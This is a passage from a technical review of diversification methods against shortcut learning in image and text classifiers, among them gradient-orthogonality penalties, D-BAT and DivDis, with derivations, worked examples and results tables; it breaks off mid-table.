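where R(g_i) is the ERM loss of model i, and h_k is the k-th training input or its feature vector from a shared extractor. The gradient is that of the highest class score. The second sum contains the dot product of the gradients for every pair of models at every training point, so it is large when models respond to the same parts of the input. Comparing weights instead would not work, because two networks can have their neurons in a different order and still compute the same function.

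A first-order Taylor expansion shows why this should matter on new data. Near a training point h_k, the output of model i is approximately

g_i(h) ≈ g_i(h_k) + (h − h_k) · ∇g_i(h_k)

The ERM loss pushes every model toward the same output at h_k, so the first term is about the same for all of them. The penalty makes their gradients differ, so the second term differs too, and the gap between the models' predictions grows as h moves away from the training point. But the approximation holds only close to h_k, and an image of a cow in a desert may be far from any training image.

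### Orthogonal models can still mix cues

Suppose an input has two features, a core feature and a shortcut, and both equal the label (+1 or −1) on every training example. The linear models with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) each use one cue and have orthogonal gradients. The models with weights (2, 1) and (−1, 2) each use both cues, but their gradients are also orthogonal, since 2 × (−1) + 1 × 2 = 0. All four models classify every training example correctly. The table gives their scores on inputs whose true label is +1, so a positive score is correct.

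| Core feature, shortcut | Weights (1, 0) | Weights (0, 1) | Weights (2, 1) | Weights (−1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 (as in training) | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 1, −1 (shortcut misleads) | 1 | −1 | 1 | −3 |
| 0.3, −1 (core feature is also faint) | 0.3 | −1 | −0.4 | −2.3 |

The mixed model (2, 1) still follows the core feature when both features have full strength, but when the core feature is faint, both mixed models are wrong, so choosing the better one doesn't help. The penalty is zero for both pairs, so it doesn't favor the clean one. Rotating the clean pair by any angle below 45 degrees gives another orthogonal pair that fits the data.

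The dot product in Teney and colleagues' objective can also be negative. The weights (3, −2) and (−2, 3) fit the training data and have a dot product of −12, so their penalty term is lower than that of the clean pair.

Orthogonality is more informative when the strength of the cues varies in the training data. In one experiment, Ross and colleagues (2018) spread the training points over the region where the two features have the same sign. The weights (−1, 2) fail there, because a positive example such as (1, 0.1) gets a score of −0.8. A linear model that is right on the whole region can't have a negative weight, and two orthogonal weight vectors without negative entries must each use a single feature. The networks trained with the penalty recovered the two single-feature rules fairly well, while an ordinary network combined the two features.

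Teney and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees a meaningful separation of cues, but they argue that the models in a large enough set cannot be broken down into simpler, locally independent ones. The orthogonal pair (2, 1) and (−1, 2) is a counterexample. No third model can be orthogonal to both in two dimensions, so the set is as large as possible, but each model still mixes the two single-cue rules.

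### Results on collages and photographs

The clearest evidence for the method comes from the four-block collages. The models were small fully connected networks that took the collages as 16×16 greyscale images. In each test set, only one block predicts the label. The table shows the best accuracy that any model in a collection reached on each test set. The last row comes from networks trained on images in which only that block predicted the label.

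| Best model's accuracy (%) | MNIST | SVHN | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 ordinary models | 99.7 | 50.0 | 51.2 | 50.1 |
| 8 diversified models | 97.3 | 82.1 | 59.6 | 55.8 |
| 32 diversified models | 95.6 | 81.8 | 69.2 | 61.1 |
| 96 diversified models | 95.8 | 84.7 | 71.7 | 61.7 |
| Trained on that block's cue | 99.7 | 89.7 | 77.4 | 68.7 |

The ordinary models all used the digit, but the diversified collections included models that used each of the other blocks. A model that did well on one block was typically near chance on the rest. No model trained with dropout, a penalty on gradient size, or spectral decoupling (which penalizes large output scores) exceeded 55% accuracy on the three harder blocks. Training the models one after another also failed, because each new model used a different pixel of the same digit.

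Teney and colleagues then tested the method on two image datasets. The first was the biased activity recognition set from Learning from Failure, whose test images show actions in unusual settings. The second was PACS, which has seven classes of objects in four styles: art paintings, cartoons, photographs and sketches. Models train on three styles and are tested on the fourth. Each collection had 64 models.

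| Accuracy (%) | Typical single model | Ensemble of all 64 | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activities, ordinary | 62.0 | 63.1 | 64.9 |
| Activities, diversified | 64.4 | 66.1 | 67.1 |
| PACS, ordinary | 82.0 | 82.0 | 82.9 |
| PACS, diversified | 82.9 | 82.5 | 84.2 |

These gains are much smaller than those on the collages. On the activities, it isn't clear that diversity caused them, because spectral decoupling and a penalty on the squared size of the gradients each produced a best model with 67.0% accuracy. The dot-product penalty can also shrink gradients as a side effect. On PACS, the best model improved by 2.4 points on cartoons but not at all on photographs.

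### The best of many models

The collage scores and the last column of the photograph table are all for the best model in a collection, and the researchers used the test data to pick that model. The best of many models scores well partly by luck, and nobody who deploys a model has labeled test data of this kind to choose with.

Chance can't explain the collage results. Each test set has 10,240 images, so the accuracy of a model that guesses has a standard deviation of about half a percentage point, and the best of 96 such models would typically score around 51%. A score of 84.7% means that some model had learned to read house numbers.

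Choosing the best model matters more for the photographs. On the activities, the best ordinary model beat the average ordinary model by 2.9 points, more than the 2.2 points the penalty added to the best model. On PACS, Teney and colleagues compare their 84.2% with published results for single models, the highest of which is 82.4%. It would be fairer to use the 82.9% of a randomly chosen diversified model, which cuts the lead from 1.8 points to 0.5.

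They reply that training and selection are separate problems, because outside information is needed only to choose among the finished models. The best model's accuracy is then an upper limit for any selection method, such as having an expert inspect the input gradients. They add that other PACS methods probably benefited from test data too, since methods that don't improve test accuracy rarely get published. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, whose review of such methods they cite, instead recommend that every method come with its own selection strategy.

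The reply justifies reporting the best model as evidence of what a collection has learned, but it doesn't cover the penalty's strength λ, which has to be set before training. For the activities, the researchers chose λ by accuracy on the test set, and they say they found no reliable way to tune it without test data. Even the scores for single models and ensembles therefore depend on test labels, as do the scores for the competing penalties, which they tuned the same way.

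They ran one check that didn't reuse the same test images, taking the models that did best on PACS art paintings and testing how well they detected horses and people in a different dataset, VLCS. The diversified models had an AUC of 79.7%, compared with 74.6% for the ordinary models and at most 76.3% for the other penalties. This suggests that the selected models' advantage carries over to new data, at least for these two classes.

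### Why the encoder stays fixed

In the experiments on photographs, the researchers trained a ResNet, froze it, and diversified only small classifiers that took its feature vectors as input. The penalty therefore compared gradients with respect to these features instead of pixels.

Ross and colleagues had recommended a fixed encoder in 2018 after finding two ways that pixel gradients can be orthogonal even when the models use the same cues. Some pixels, such as those at the edge of an MNIST image, never change. A model can have huge gradients at these pixels without affecting its training accuracy, and those gradients dominate the comparison. Two models can also recognize the same object from alternate pixels, with one using the black squares of a chessboard pattern and the other using the white squares.

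Training the encoder with the penalty creates another loophole, because the encoder can copy one cue into several features (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022, *Predicting is not Understanding*). If two features both encode the background, two classifiers can each use a different one, so their gradients are orthogonal even though both rely on the background. Lee and colleagues saw this kind of failure on the collages when 16 or 32 models shared all their layers except the last. None of those models scored above 51% on the three harder blocks.

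With a frozen encoder, the gradient penalty can only find new uses for features the encoder already has. Refitting the last layer has the same limit, but the gradient penalty needs outside information only to choose λ and the final model, not to fit the classifiers.

### A version that needs fewer models

Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad also changed the penalty to deal with irrelevant pixel directions. Natural images vary in far fewer ways than their number of pixels would allow. Neighboring pixels usually change together, for example. The researchers learn these typical variations from unlabeled images, using either principal component analysis or an autoencoder, a network trained to compress images and reconstruct them. They then add a second penalty,

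‖proj(∇f(x)) − ∇f(x)‖²

where proj keeps only the part of the gradient that lies along the typical variations. A model that responds to isolated pixels pays a high penalty.

On a slightly different version of the collages, the original dot-product penalty reached an average of 64.2% over the four test sets with 8 models and needed 128 models to reach 79.2%. The new version of the penalty reached 76.2% with 8 models. Training each model further on the pixels most relevant to it raised the average to 84.8%, close to the 85.5% of networks trained on each block's cue. The method worked well with 4 to 24 models and got worse with more, which fits the researchers' estimate that the images vary in about 24 independent ways.

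This efficiency requires extra information from unlabeled images, which should ideally resemble the images the model will be used on. For the collages, the unlabeled images came from the training and test sets combined, so they included blocks in every combination.

On Camelyon17, the tumor images from several hospitals, the researchers trained 12 linear classifiers on the frozen features of an existing network. The best one reached 82.5% accuracy at the test hospital, versus 68.4% for ERM on the same features. When they repeated this with ten existing networks, the gain ranged from 0.9 to 15.1 points and the final accuracy from 63.7% to 84.3%, so the result depended heavily on the network used.

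Choosing a classifier also remained a problem, because the best one for the validation hospital was usually not the best for the test hospital. A few labels from the test hospital would probably solve this, since accuracy on 1% of the test images (fewer than 1,000) had a correlation of 0.999 with accuracy on the full test set.

### Failure on completely correlated Waterbirds

Lee and colleagues reimplemented the 2021 method and tested it on Waterbirds without the minority groups. With two models, it reached a worst-group accuracy of 33.4%, about the same as two independently trained networks (34.8%). Their own method, which makes two output heads disagree on unlabeled images, reached 82.4%.

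The comparison is not entirely even, because it used two models where Teney and colleagues used 8 to 96, and the winning method also had unlabeled images of birds on both backgrounds. But more models may not be enough for larger images. With 16 models, the reimplementation reached 86.3%, 65.9% and 60.8% on the three harder collage blocks at the original size. When Lee and colleagues doubled the width and height of the images, all three scores fell to about 50%. They attribute the drop to the larger number of input dimensions.

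*Agree to Disagree* (Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar difficulty with small changes to the input. The researchers tried to make two models disagree on slightly altered training examples. This worked for points in a plane but not for deep networks with complex inputs, because there is nearly always a tiny alteration that changes such a network's output. Models can also detect the background in a photograph of a waterbird in many ways. One model could respond to the color of the water and another to the texture of the waves, and their gradients could be orthogonal even though neither uses the bird.

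## How does forcing models to disagree on unlabeled data uncover other cues?

Two models that detect the background in different ways can have orthogonal gradients, but both will still predict "landbird" for a waterbird in a forest. A model that relies on the bird will predict "waterbird". Two methods from 2022, D-BAT and DivDis, therefore compare the models' predictions instead of their gradients. Both follow the same plan:

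1. Train several models to fit the labeled data.
2. Add a loss that makes their predictions differ on unlabeled images in which the cues point to different labels.
3. Use outside information to choose one of the models.

The unlabeled images show where the candidate rules differ, but not which cue is correct. The training images can't show where the rules differ, because all the rules that fit those images give the same answers on them.

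### D-BAT: training a second model to contradict the first

*Agree to Disagree* derives D-BAT ("diversity-by-disagreement training") from a bound on a loss that can't be measured without target labels. Let L(h, h′) be the average loss of model h on the unlabeled target images when the predictions of another model, h′, serve as the labels. The bounded loss is L(h₁, h_true), where h₁ is a trained model and h_true gives the correct labels.

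The derivation assumes that at least one rule is optimal on both the training data and the target data. That rule gives the correct labels on the target images, and it belongs to the set H of all rules that fit the training data. The unknown loss therefore can't exceed the largest loss that any member of H would produce:

L(h₁, h_true) ≤ max over h₂ in H of L(h₁, h₂)

The right-hand side involves no target labels. The rule h₂ that reaches the maximum fits the training data but disagrees with h₁ as much as possible on the target images. D-BAT trains a second model to approximate this rule.

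Suppose h₁ is trained on Waterbirds without the minority groups and classifies by background, and the target images contain all four groups in equal numbers. If every rule in H is correct whenever bird and background match, rules in H can disagree with h₁ only on the half of the images where they don't match. The rule that classifies by bird disagrees with h₁ on all of that half, so the bound on h₁'s error rate is 50%, which is also its true error rate.

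The assumption excludes structural shortcuts like the surgeons' ink marks, because the rule the engineer wants is then not in H.

To train the second model, D-BAT minimizes

ERM loss of h₂ + α × the average over unlabeled images of −log(p₁q₂ + q₁p₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two models give to "waterbird", q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities they give to "landbird", and α sets the strength of the second term. The sum inside the logarithm is the probability that the models would give different answers if each drew its answer at random from its own predicted probabilities. If both models give "waterbird" a probability of 0.9, the sum is 0.18 and the loss is 1.71. If the second model gives it 0.1 instead, the sum is 0.82 and the loss falls to 0.20.

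The first model trains with ordinary ERM and stays fixed while the second trains. The researchers tried training both together, but found it unstable. In a two-dimensional test, joint training produced two relatively simple rules, but they were more complex than the ones from sequential training and did not include the simplest rule, which ERM finds. The researchers wanted to keep that rule because nobody knows in advance whether the simplest cue is spurious. More models can be added, each penalized for agreeing with all the earlier ones. With more than two classes, the loss treats one model's predicted class as the first option and all other classes together as the second.

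The paper proves that forcing disagreement uncovers a second cue in a small idealized case. Two binary cues, color and shape, both equal the label on every training example, and the first model uses color. The unlabeled examples are the two combinations missing from the training data. When color is 1 and shape is 0, the first model predicts 1, so the second must predict 0. When color is 0 and shape is 1, the second must predict 1. In both cases its prediction equals the shape, so it has learned the shape rule. The proof requires unlabeled examples in which the cues conflict.

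### DivDis: training heads whose answers are unrelated

Lee and colleagues use a single network with several output heads on a shared feature extractor. Their method, DivDis, trains all the heads at once to minimize

Σ_i CE(f_i) + λ₁ Σ_{i≠j} I(f_i, f_j) + λ₂ Σ_i KL(p_i ‖ p)

The first term is the ordinary classification loss of each head on the labeled data. The second is the mutual information between each pair of heads' predictions on the unlabeled images, which measures how much one head's answer reveals about the other's:

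I(f_i, f_j) = Σ_{a,b} p_ij(a, b) × ln[p_ij(a, b) / (p_i(a) p_j(b))]

Here p_ij(a, b) is the share of unlabeled images for which head i predicts a and head j predicts b, and p_i(a) is the share for which head i predicts a. The method estimates these shares from the predicted probabilities in each batch.

The third term penalizes the difference between each head's label proportions p_i and an expected set p, which can be the proportions in the training data. The second term alone would not prevent a head from predicting "landbird" for every unlabeled image, because that head would have zero mutual information with any other head. Adding the third term raised worst-group accuracy on completely correlated Waterbirds from 77.5% to 82.4%, but made little difference on two completely correlated versions of CelebA.

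Two heads that share a feature extractor can't lower this penalty by using separate copies of the background, as they could with the gradient penalty, because they would still give the same answers on the unlabeled images. Lee and colleagues trained two heads on a simple two-dimensional problem. Both first learned roughly the rule that ERM finds, but after about 100 steps they diverged, and each ended up using a different coordinate. A training step takes about twice as much computation as with ERM because the network also processes a batch of unlabeled images.

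### Should the models give opposite answers?

D-BAT and DivDis reward different kinds of disagreement. The table shows how often each combination of answers occurs for three pairs of binary heads, where each head predicts "waterbird" for half of the unlabeled images.

| Pair of heads | Both say waterbird | Only the first does | Only the second does | Neither does | Mutual information | Images with different answers |
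|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0 | 50% |
| Identical | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 | 0% |
| Exactly opposite | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 | 100% |

For the identical pair, the mutual information is 2 × 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.25) = ln 2. The opposite pair has the same value because either head's prediction determines the other's. DivDis therefore penalizes opposite heads as much as identical ones, and its penalty is lowest when the heads are independent. D-BAT's loss is instead lowest for the opposite pair.

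Lee and colleagues defend the penalty on opposite answers by pointing out that one head could reverse another's answer on every unlabeled image while using the same features. *Agree to Disagree* replies that mutual information is the wrong measure. In its example, the data are points in a plane, with the training data in two diagonally opposite quadrants and the unlabeled data only in the other two. The first model separates the classes with a horizontal line. The natural alternative is a vertical line, which gives the opposite answer for every unlabeled point. Maximizing disagreement selects the vertical line, while minimizing mutual information selects a diagonal line that mixes the two coordinates.

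Whether this criticism holds depends on the unlabeled data. In Lee and colleagues' version of this problem, the unlabeled points cover all four quadrants. The horizontal and vertical rules agree on half of them and differ on the other half, so the rules are independent, with zero mutual information. The same is true of a bird rule and a background rule on the balanced Waterbirds validation images. Mutual information thus suits unlabeled data that contain every combination of the cues equally often, while D-BAT's loss suits data in which the cues always conflict.

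On mixed data, D-BAT also rewards the second model for contradicting the first on images where both cues are right. The ERM loss has to counteract this, which may be why D-BAT needed a smaller α when the unlabeled images resembled the training images. But D-BAT works with small batches because its loss is a sum over single images, while a good estimate of mutual information takes many images at once.

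### Choosing among the hypotheses

After training, someone still has to find out which head relies on the core feature. Lee and colleagues describe three ways to do this.

To choose between the heads, the method ranks the unlabeled images by the total difference between the heads' predictions. A person labels the top few, and the head with the most correct answers is selected. With two heads and two classes, exactly one head is right whenever they give opposite answers, so every such label favors one head over the other. On the completely correlated MNIST–CIFAR images, one label was enough to select the better head. Most of the other image and text experiments used 16.

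**Labels for random images.** People can collect these before training, since the choice of images doesn't depend on the heads. But many of the labels will be for images on which the heads agree, which say nothing about which head is better. On MNIST–CIFAR, 32 random labels were enough. Lee and colleagues also prove that

m = 2(ln 2N − ln δ) / Δ²

random labels are enough to pick the best of N heads with probability at least 1 − δ, where Δ is the difference in error rate between the best head and the second best. For two heads and a 95% chance of success, the formula gives 98 labels if the error rates differ by 30 percentage points and 877 if they differ by 10. A small difference takes many labels to detect, but choosing the wrong head then also costs less.

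A person can compare the heads' Grad-CAM heatmaps on ordinary training images, without target labels. In Lee and colleagues' MNIST–CIFAR examples, one head's heatmap covers the digit and the other's covers the photograph, even though both heads predict the same label. This works when the cues occupy different parts of the image and the person knows which part matters. It would be less useful for telling color from shape.

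D-BAT chooses between its two models by their accuracy on a labeled validation set. In its experiments on joined images, the shortcut is random in that set, so the validation labels give the same kind of information as the labels DivDis requests, but there are more of them.

A user who can't choose between the models could average them, but this often lowers accuracy somewhat. On Camelyon17, the better D-BAT model reached 93.1% and the average of the two reached 91.9%. Averaging can also help flag unfamiliar images. *Agree to Disagree* trained models on five CIFAR-10 classes, used the other five as unlabeled data, and tested on images from a different dataset, CIFAR-100. Ordinary ensembles gave many of these images a probability above 0.9 for some class. The D-BAT ensemble's highest probabilities mostly stayed below 0.7, and its accuracy on the classes it had learned was only 0.8 points lower.

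### Results when the shortcut predicts every label

Lee and colleagues removed the minority groups from the training sets of three standard benchmarks and used the original validation data, without labels, as the unlabeled data. For CelebA, they made four tasks, each with a different label and shortcut. They gave DivDis two heads and used 16 target labels to choose between them.

| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Shortcut | ERM | Group DRO | DivDis |
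|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background | 7.0 | 47.1 | 82.4 |
| CelebA, mouth slightly open | Lipstick | 57.0 | 59.3 | 85.6 |
| CelebA, attractive | Smiling | 41.1 | 61.3 | 68.5 |
| CelebA, wavy hair | High cheekbones | 71.9 | 83.7 | 67.1 |
| CelebA, heavy makeup | Big lips | 23.0 | 21.7 | 73.5 |
| MultiNLI | Negation words | 22.8 | 39.8 | 71.5 |

DivDis had the best score on five of the six tasks, with gains over group DRO of 7 to 52 points. On the sixth, wavy hair, it did worse than ERM. ERM and group DRO had neither unlabeled target data nor minority examples, so the table shows how much the extra information helps, not which algorithm would do better with the same information.

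On Waterbirds, an ordinary ensemble of two networks reached 34.8%. Choosing between the two networks the way DivDis chooses between its heads raised this only to 36.0%, so almost all of DivDis's advantage comes from training the heads to differ. The 34.8% is hard to reconcile with the 7.0% that the same paper reports for a single ERM network, but both figures are below chance and far below DivDis's 82.4%.

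A fairer comparison gives every method some target labels. In one baseline, Lee and colleagues trained an ERM network with up to 128 minority examples added to its training data. In the other, they refit the last layer of an ERM network on a balanced set of up to 128 examples. On Waterbirds and CelebA, DivDis with 4 labels beat both baselines with 128. DivDis also had the unlabeled images, but these are usually much cheaper to collect than labels.

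The method can also find more than two cues. On the four-block collages, DivDis with four heads reached 99.4% on the MNIST digit, 75.1% on the house number, 66.1% on the garment and 53.4% on the CIFAR photograph, the last barely above the 50% expected from guessing. Doubling the width and height of the images, which made the gradient penalty fail, changed these scores by only a few points. On the original small images, however, collections of up to 96 models trained with the gradient penalty did better than DivDis.

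### Results on the standard benchmarks

With the usual 5% of minority examples in the training set, DivDis has less of an advantage. Its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 85.6% when tuned for the worst group, about a point below Just Train Twice. Tuning for average accuracy lowered DivDis only to 81.0%, while Just Train Twice lost 24 points. Lee and colleagues also report that accuracy on held-out training data was a good guide to the best settings, which would remove the need for group labels in tuning. On CelebA hair color, DivDis scored 55.0% with either kind of tuning, which is better than Just Train Twice when tuned for average accuracy but far worse when tuned for the worst group.

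D-BAT raised average test accuracy on Waterbirds from 86.0% to 88.7%. These averages are not comparable with worst-group scores.

On chest X-rays, where drains are a shortcut for detecting a collapsed lung, DivDis raised the AUC for patients without a drain from 0.717 to 0.737 and left it almost unchanged for those with one. The researchers selected the unlabeled images so that half showed a drain, which requires someone to know about the shortcut and annotate which images contain it.

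### When the unlabeled data come from somewhere else

When a model is trained, there may be no unlabeled images from the exact conditions in which it will be used. *Agree to Disagree* therefore tested D-BAT on several datasets both with unlabeled images from the test distribution and with unlabeled images from a different distribution.

| Test accuracy (%) | ERM | D-BAT, unlabeled data like the test data | D-BAT, unlabeled data from elsewhere |
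|---|---|---|---|
| Digit joined to a garment | 52.9 | 94.8 | 89.0 |
| Digit joined to a car or truck | 50.0 | 73.3 | 58.0 |
| Camelyon17 | 80.3 | 93.1 | 88.8 |

The digit in the joined images was the shortcut and predicted every training label. For the last column, the researchers joined zeros and ones to pictures of other things, such as frogs and cats instead of cars and trucks. The second model has to respond to something other than the digit to contradict the first on these images, but a feature that distinguishes frogs from cats may not help much to tell a car from a truck. The drop was much smaller for garments, perhaps because garments are easier to tell apart.

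For the Camelyon17 result in the last column, D-BAT used unlabeled tissue images from the validation hospital, while the test images came from another hospital. It still gained 8.5 points over ERM. In both versions, the researchers used labeled images from the validation hospital to choose the settings and the better model.

DivDis reached 90.4% on Camelyon17, also with unlabeled images from the validation hospital, so it is comparable to D-BAT's 88.8%, not its 93.1%. The difference of 1.6 points is about as large as the variation between runs. NoisyStudent, which trains a network on labels that an earlier network predicted, did best among five other methods that use unlabeled data, at 86.7%.

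On Office-Home, a collection of everyday objects in four visual styles, D-BAT gained less than a point with either kind of unlabeled data. Disagreement seems to help most when a few distinct cues explain the training labels. How much it helps also depends on the network architecture and on how often the cues conflict in the unlabeled images.

### Generating the images for disagreement

If no suitable unlabeled images exist, an engineer could try to create them. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles* (Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2023) uses a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into images by removing the noise in small steps. The diffusion model trains on the same images as the classifier, in which the cues are completely correlated. Even if every heart in the training set has one color, the model can still sometimes generate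 a heart of another color, and the color rule and the shape rule give that image different labels.

The images a diffusion model generates depend on how long it is trained. On a dataset of simple colored shapes, a model stopped very early generated many new combinations, but the images did not look like the training data. A model trained for too long reproduced the training data, including the correlation. Between these stages, the model produced plausible images with some new combinations. The researchers generated 3,000 images for each dataset and trained ensembles of 100 small ResNets to disagree on them, using five disagreement losses, one based on DivDis.

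They then tested each network on several test sets, each with only one cue that predicted the label. They assigned each network to the cue on which it scored highest. Without a disagreement loss, all 100 networks relied on the shortcut. The table shows the largest share of networks that any of the five losses moved to another cue.

| Dataset | Shortcut | Moved by generated images | Moved by real images |
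|---|---|---|---|
| Colored shapes | Color | 11% | 16% |
| UTKFace portraits | Ethnicity | 23% | 38% |
| CelebA portraits | Pale skin | 9% | 14% |

In every case, at least 77% of the networks still relied on shortcuts, although the paper's abstract describes the method as sufficient to remove that dependence. On the researchers' measures of how much predictions varied, the ensembles trained on generated images were almost always within 5% of those trained on real ones, so varied predictions don't guarantee that many networks have switched to another cue. Accuracy on ordinary validation images also fell in most cases. With the losses that turned the most networks away from the shortcut, it dropped from 100% to 78% on the colored shapes and from 86% to 65% on CelebA.

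Scimeca and colleagues still used some real target-like images, in which the cues were uncorrelated, to help set the strength of each disagreement loss. Someone would also need labels or heatmaps to find the few networks that had learned the right cue.

### Keeping several hypotheses while the model is in use

Once a model is in use, the inputs it receives are unlabeled target data. Test-time adaptation adjusts a trained network on these inputs as they arrive. A common approach changes only the normalization layers, which rescale the signals inside the network, to minimize the entropy of the predictions. Entropy is zero when the network is completely confident and highest when it gives every class the same probability.

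A network's predictions can have low entropy and still be wrong. A 99% probability of "waterbird" and a 99% probability of "landbird" have the same entropy, so two adapted networks can score equally well on this measure and give opposite answers. Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, ran an existing adaptation method, DeYO, five times on blurred ImageNet photographs, changing only the random seed. The final entropy stayed between 0.241 and 0.249, but accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%.

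Their method adapts three copies of the normalization layers at once and adds a term that encourages the copies to differ. They tried several such terms, including one that makes the copies' predictions differ and another that does the same for their input gradients, as in the work of Teney and colleagues. (The printed formula for the gradient term has a sign that would reward similar gradients, although the text describes the opposite.) The final prediction is the average over the three copies, so no target labels are needed to choose among them. Running three copies takes about three times as much computation as running one.

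| Average accuracy (%) | DeYO | Three copies, no term to separate them | Predictions pushed apart | Gradients pushed apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 86.5 | 87.9 | 88.5 | 89.2 |
| Colored MNIST | 76.9 | 79.2 | 80.2 | 81.3 |

About half of the improvement on each dataset comes just from averaging three copies. Shamsi and colleagues report only average accuracy for these datasets, so the gain on minority groups is unknown. Averaging also limits the influence of any single copy. If two of the three confidently rely on the background, the averaged prediction will usually match theirs, even if the third has learned to rely on the bird.

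## When does disagreement fail to find the right cue?

D-BAT and DivDis reward different amounts of disagreement, so each suits unlabeled data in which the cues conflict at a particular rate. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) measured how they perform at other rates. It describes a dataset by its **spurious ratio**, the share of examples on which the spurious and true rules give the same answer. In Waterbirds, this is the share of images whose background matches the bird. The ratio is 0.95 in the training set, 1 when the minority groups are missing, and 0.5 in the validation set. A ratio of 0 means that every background is misleading.

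### Where each loss recovers the true rule

Benoit and colleagues return to the two-quadrant problem from the debate over the two losses, with points in a square centered on the origin. The true rule separates the classes with a vertical line and the spurious rule with a horizontal one. The first model learns the spurious rule, and the second can learn any straight line through the origin.

If the unlabeled points have a spurious ratio of r, the true rule contradicts the first model on a share 1 − r of them. D-BAT favors contradicting the first model on every point, which the true rule does only at r = 0. DivDis favors independent answers, which here means contradicting the first model on half of the points. The true rule does that only at r = 0.5. (For a fair comparison, the researchers trained the DivDis models one after the other, as D-BAT does.)

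At lower ratios, DivDis learns a tilted line. Its angle from the horizontal is

β = 90° − arctan((1 − 2r) / (1 − r))

This gives 45° at r = 0, 56° at r = 0.25, and the correct 90° at r = 0.5. On test points spread evenly over the square, the 45° line is wrong 25% of the time and the 56° line 17%.

D-BAT's error at r = 0.5 is worse, because both rules are now right on half of the unlabeled points. If the models' probabilities are exactly 0 or 1, agreeing on even one unlabeled point makes the loss infinite. The second model therefore learns the exact reverse of the spurious rule, which misclassifies every training point. Real models don't reach these extremes, but when the researchers trained linear classifiers with a strong disagreement term, the decision boundary rotated toward this reversed rule as the ratio rose.

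### The same test on images

The same test was repeated on joined images, with a digit as the shortcut and a garment or a vehicle as the core feature. The shortcut predicted every training label, and only the ratio in the unlabeled images varied. D-BAT again did best at a ratio of 0 and DivDis at 0.5, and accuracy was up to 30 points lower at other ratios. At a ratio of 1, both methods did no better than chance because the unlabeled images contained no conflicts. Changing the strength of the disagreement term or adding hypotheses did not make up for an unsuitable ratio.

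Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on MNIST–CIFAR images at the ratio where it works best, because the digits and vehicles in their unlabeled set were unrelated. *Agree to Disagree* also used target-like images with random digits, so D-BAT's 73.3% on the same kind of task was measured at a ratio that does not suit it.

The effect was much smaller on CelebA, with gender as the shortcut for hair color. Raising the ratio from 0 to 0.5 lowered D-BAT's average accuracy from 84.6% to 82.8% and raised sequential DivDis's from 84.8% to 86.1%. At a ratio of 1, D-BAT reached only 74.6% and sequential DivDis only 73.2%. On this dataset, having some conflicts in the unlabeled data mattered far more than matching the loss to their frequency.

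Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, found the same two best ratios when they averaged results over six image and text datasets. D-BAT's median accuracy was low at every ratio. Daniels and colleagues suggest that some of the datasets have two cues of similar simplicity. The first model may then use a mixture of both, and training a second model to contradict that mixture doesn't isolate either cue.

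Neither loss suits data with a high ratio, and unlabeled data from real use will often have one. For example, most cows stand on grass wherever they are photographed, so a random collection of new images may contain few conflicts between the animal and the background.

### Too many ways to disagree

Even at a suitable ratio, the disagreement term alone does not determine how the unlabeled images should be labeled. Ten images and two classes allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 labelings, and a sufficiently flexible network can fit the training set while producing any of them. One labeling contradicts the first model on all ten images, and it is correct only if the first model is wrong on all of them. Another 252 contradict it on exactly five. Each additional image doubles the total number of labelings.

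Training more hypotheses doesn't guarantee that one will use the right cue. Benoit and colleagues prove that 2n − 1 hypotheses on n points can differ from one another on at least half the points while none does better than chance. Their proof uses the Hadamard code, a set of binary strings that differ from one another in at least half their positions.

Suppose, for example, that four images have the true labels 1100. The seven labelings 1010, 1001, 0110, 0101, 1111, 0000 and 0011 differ from each other on at least two images, but none matches more than two of the true labels.

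The proof shows that such useless sets exist, but training might still avoid them. Networks learn some labelings much more readily than others, so Benoit and colleagues checked whether the second hypotheses were easy to learn. They trained pairs of networks from different starting weights on the same labeling and measured how often each pair agreed on new images. On CIFAR-10, divided into two sets of five classes, the pairs agreed 83% of the time for the true labeling and 63% when the labels outside the training set were random. For the labelings that D-BAT and DivDis produced, they agreed 82% and 81% of the time. These hypotheses were therefore regular patterns that a network could learn, but they were only 60.1% and 57.3% accurate on the true task.

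### Disagreeing without a new cue

*Agree to Disagree* describes how D-BAT can fail without the second model learning a new feature of the object. If the unlabeled images look different from the training images, the second model can learn to tell the two sets apart. It can then match the first model's predictions on the training images and reverse them on the unlabeled ones. This keeps both parts of the loss low, even though the second model relies on the same shortcut as the first. According to the paper, this failure should occur whenever telling the datasets apart is easier than learning another cue.

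This may be one reason D-BAT did worse on MNIST–CIFAR when the unlabeled images showed frogs and cats instead of cars and trucks. DivDis penalizes a complete reversal, but a head could still make its predictions independent of the first head's without learning the core feature, by reversing the first head's answers on a random half of the unlabeled images.

Larger networks can find such solutions more easily, so the D-BAT paper gives the disagreement term less weight for larger networks. Across its experiments, the weight ranged from 1 down to one millionth.

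### The network matters as much as the loss

Because many hypotheses satisfy the loss, the result depends on which ones a given network learns most easily. Benoit and colleagues tried ten combinations of architecture and pretraining on Office-Home and on Waterbirds without its minority groups. The table shows average accuracy on Office-Home and worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds for six of these combinations. A vision transformer is a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. MoCo-v2, MAE and DINO are methods for pretraining on unlabeled images.

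| Network and pretraining | Office-Home, ERM (%) | Office-Home, D-BAT (%) | Office-Home, DivDis (%) | Waterbirds, ERM (%) | Waterbirds, D-BAT (%) | Waterbirds, DivDis (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, none | 10.4 | 9.5 | 7.0 | 8.6 | 15.0 | 25.0 |
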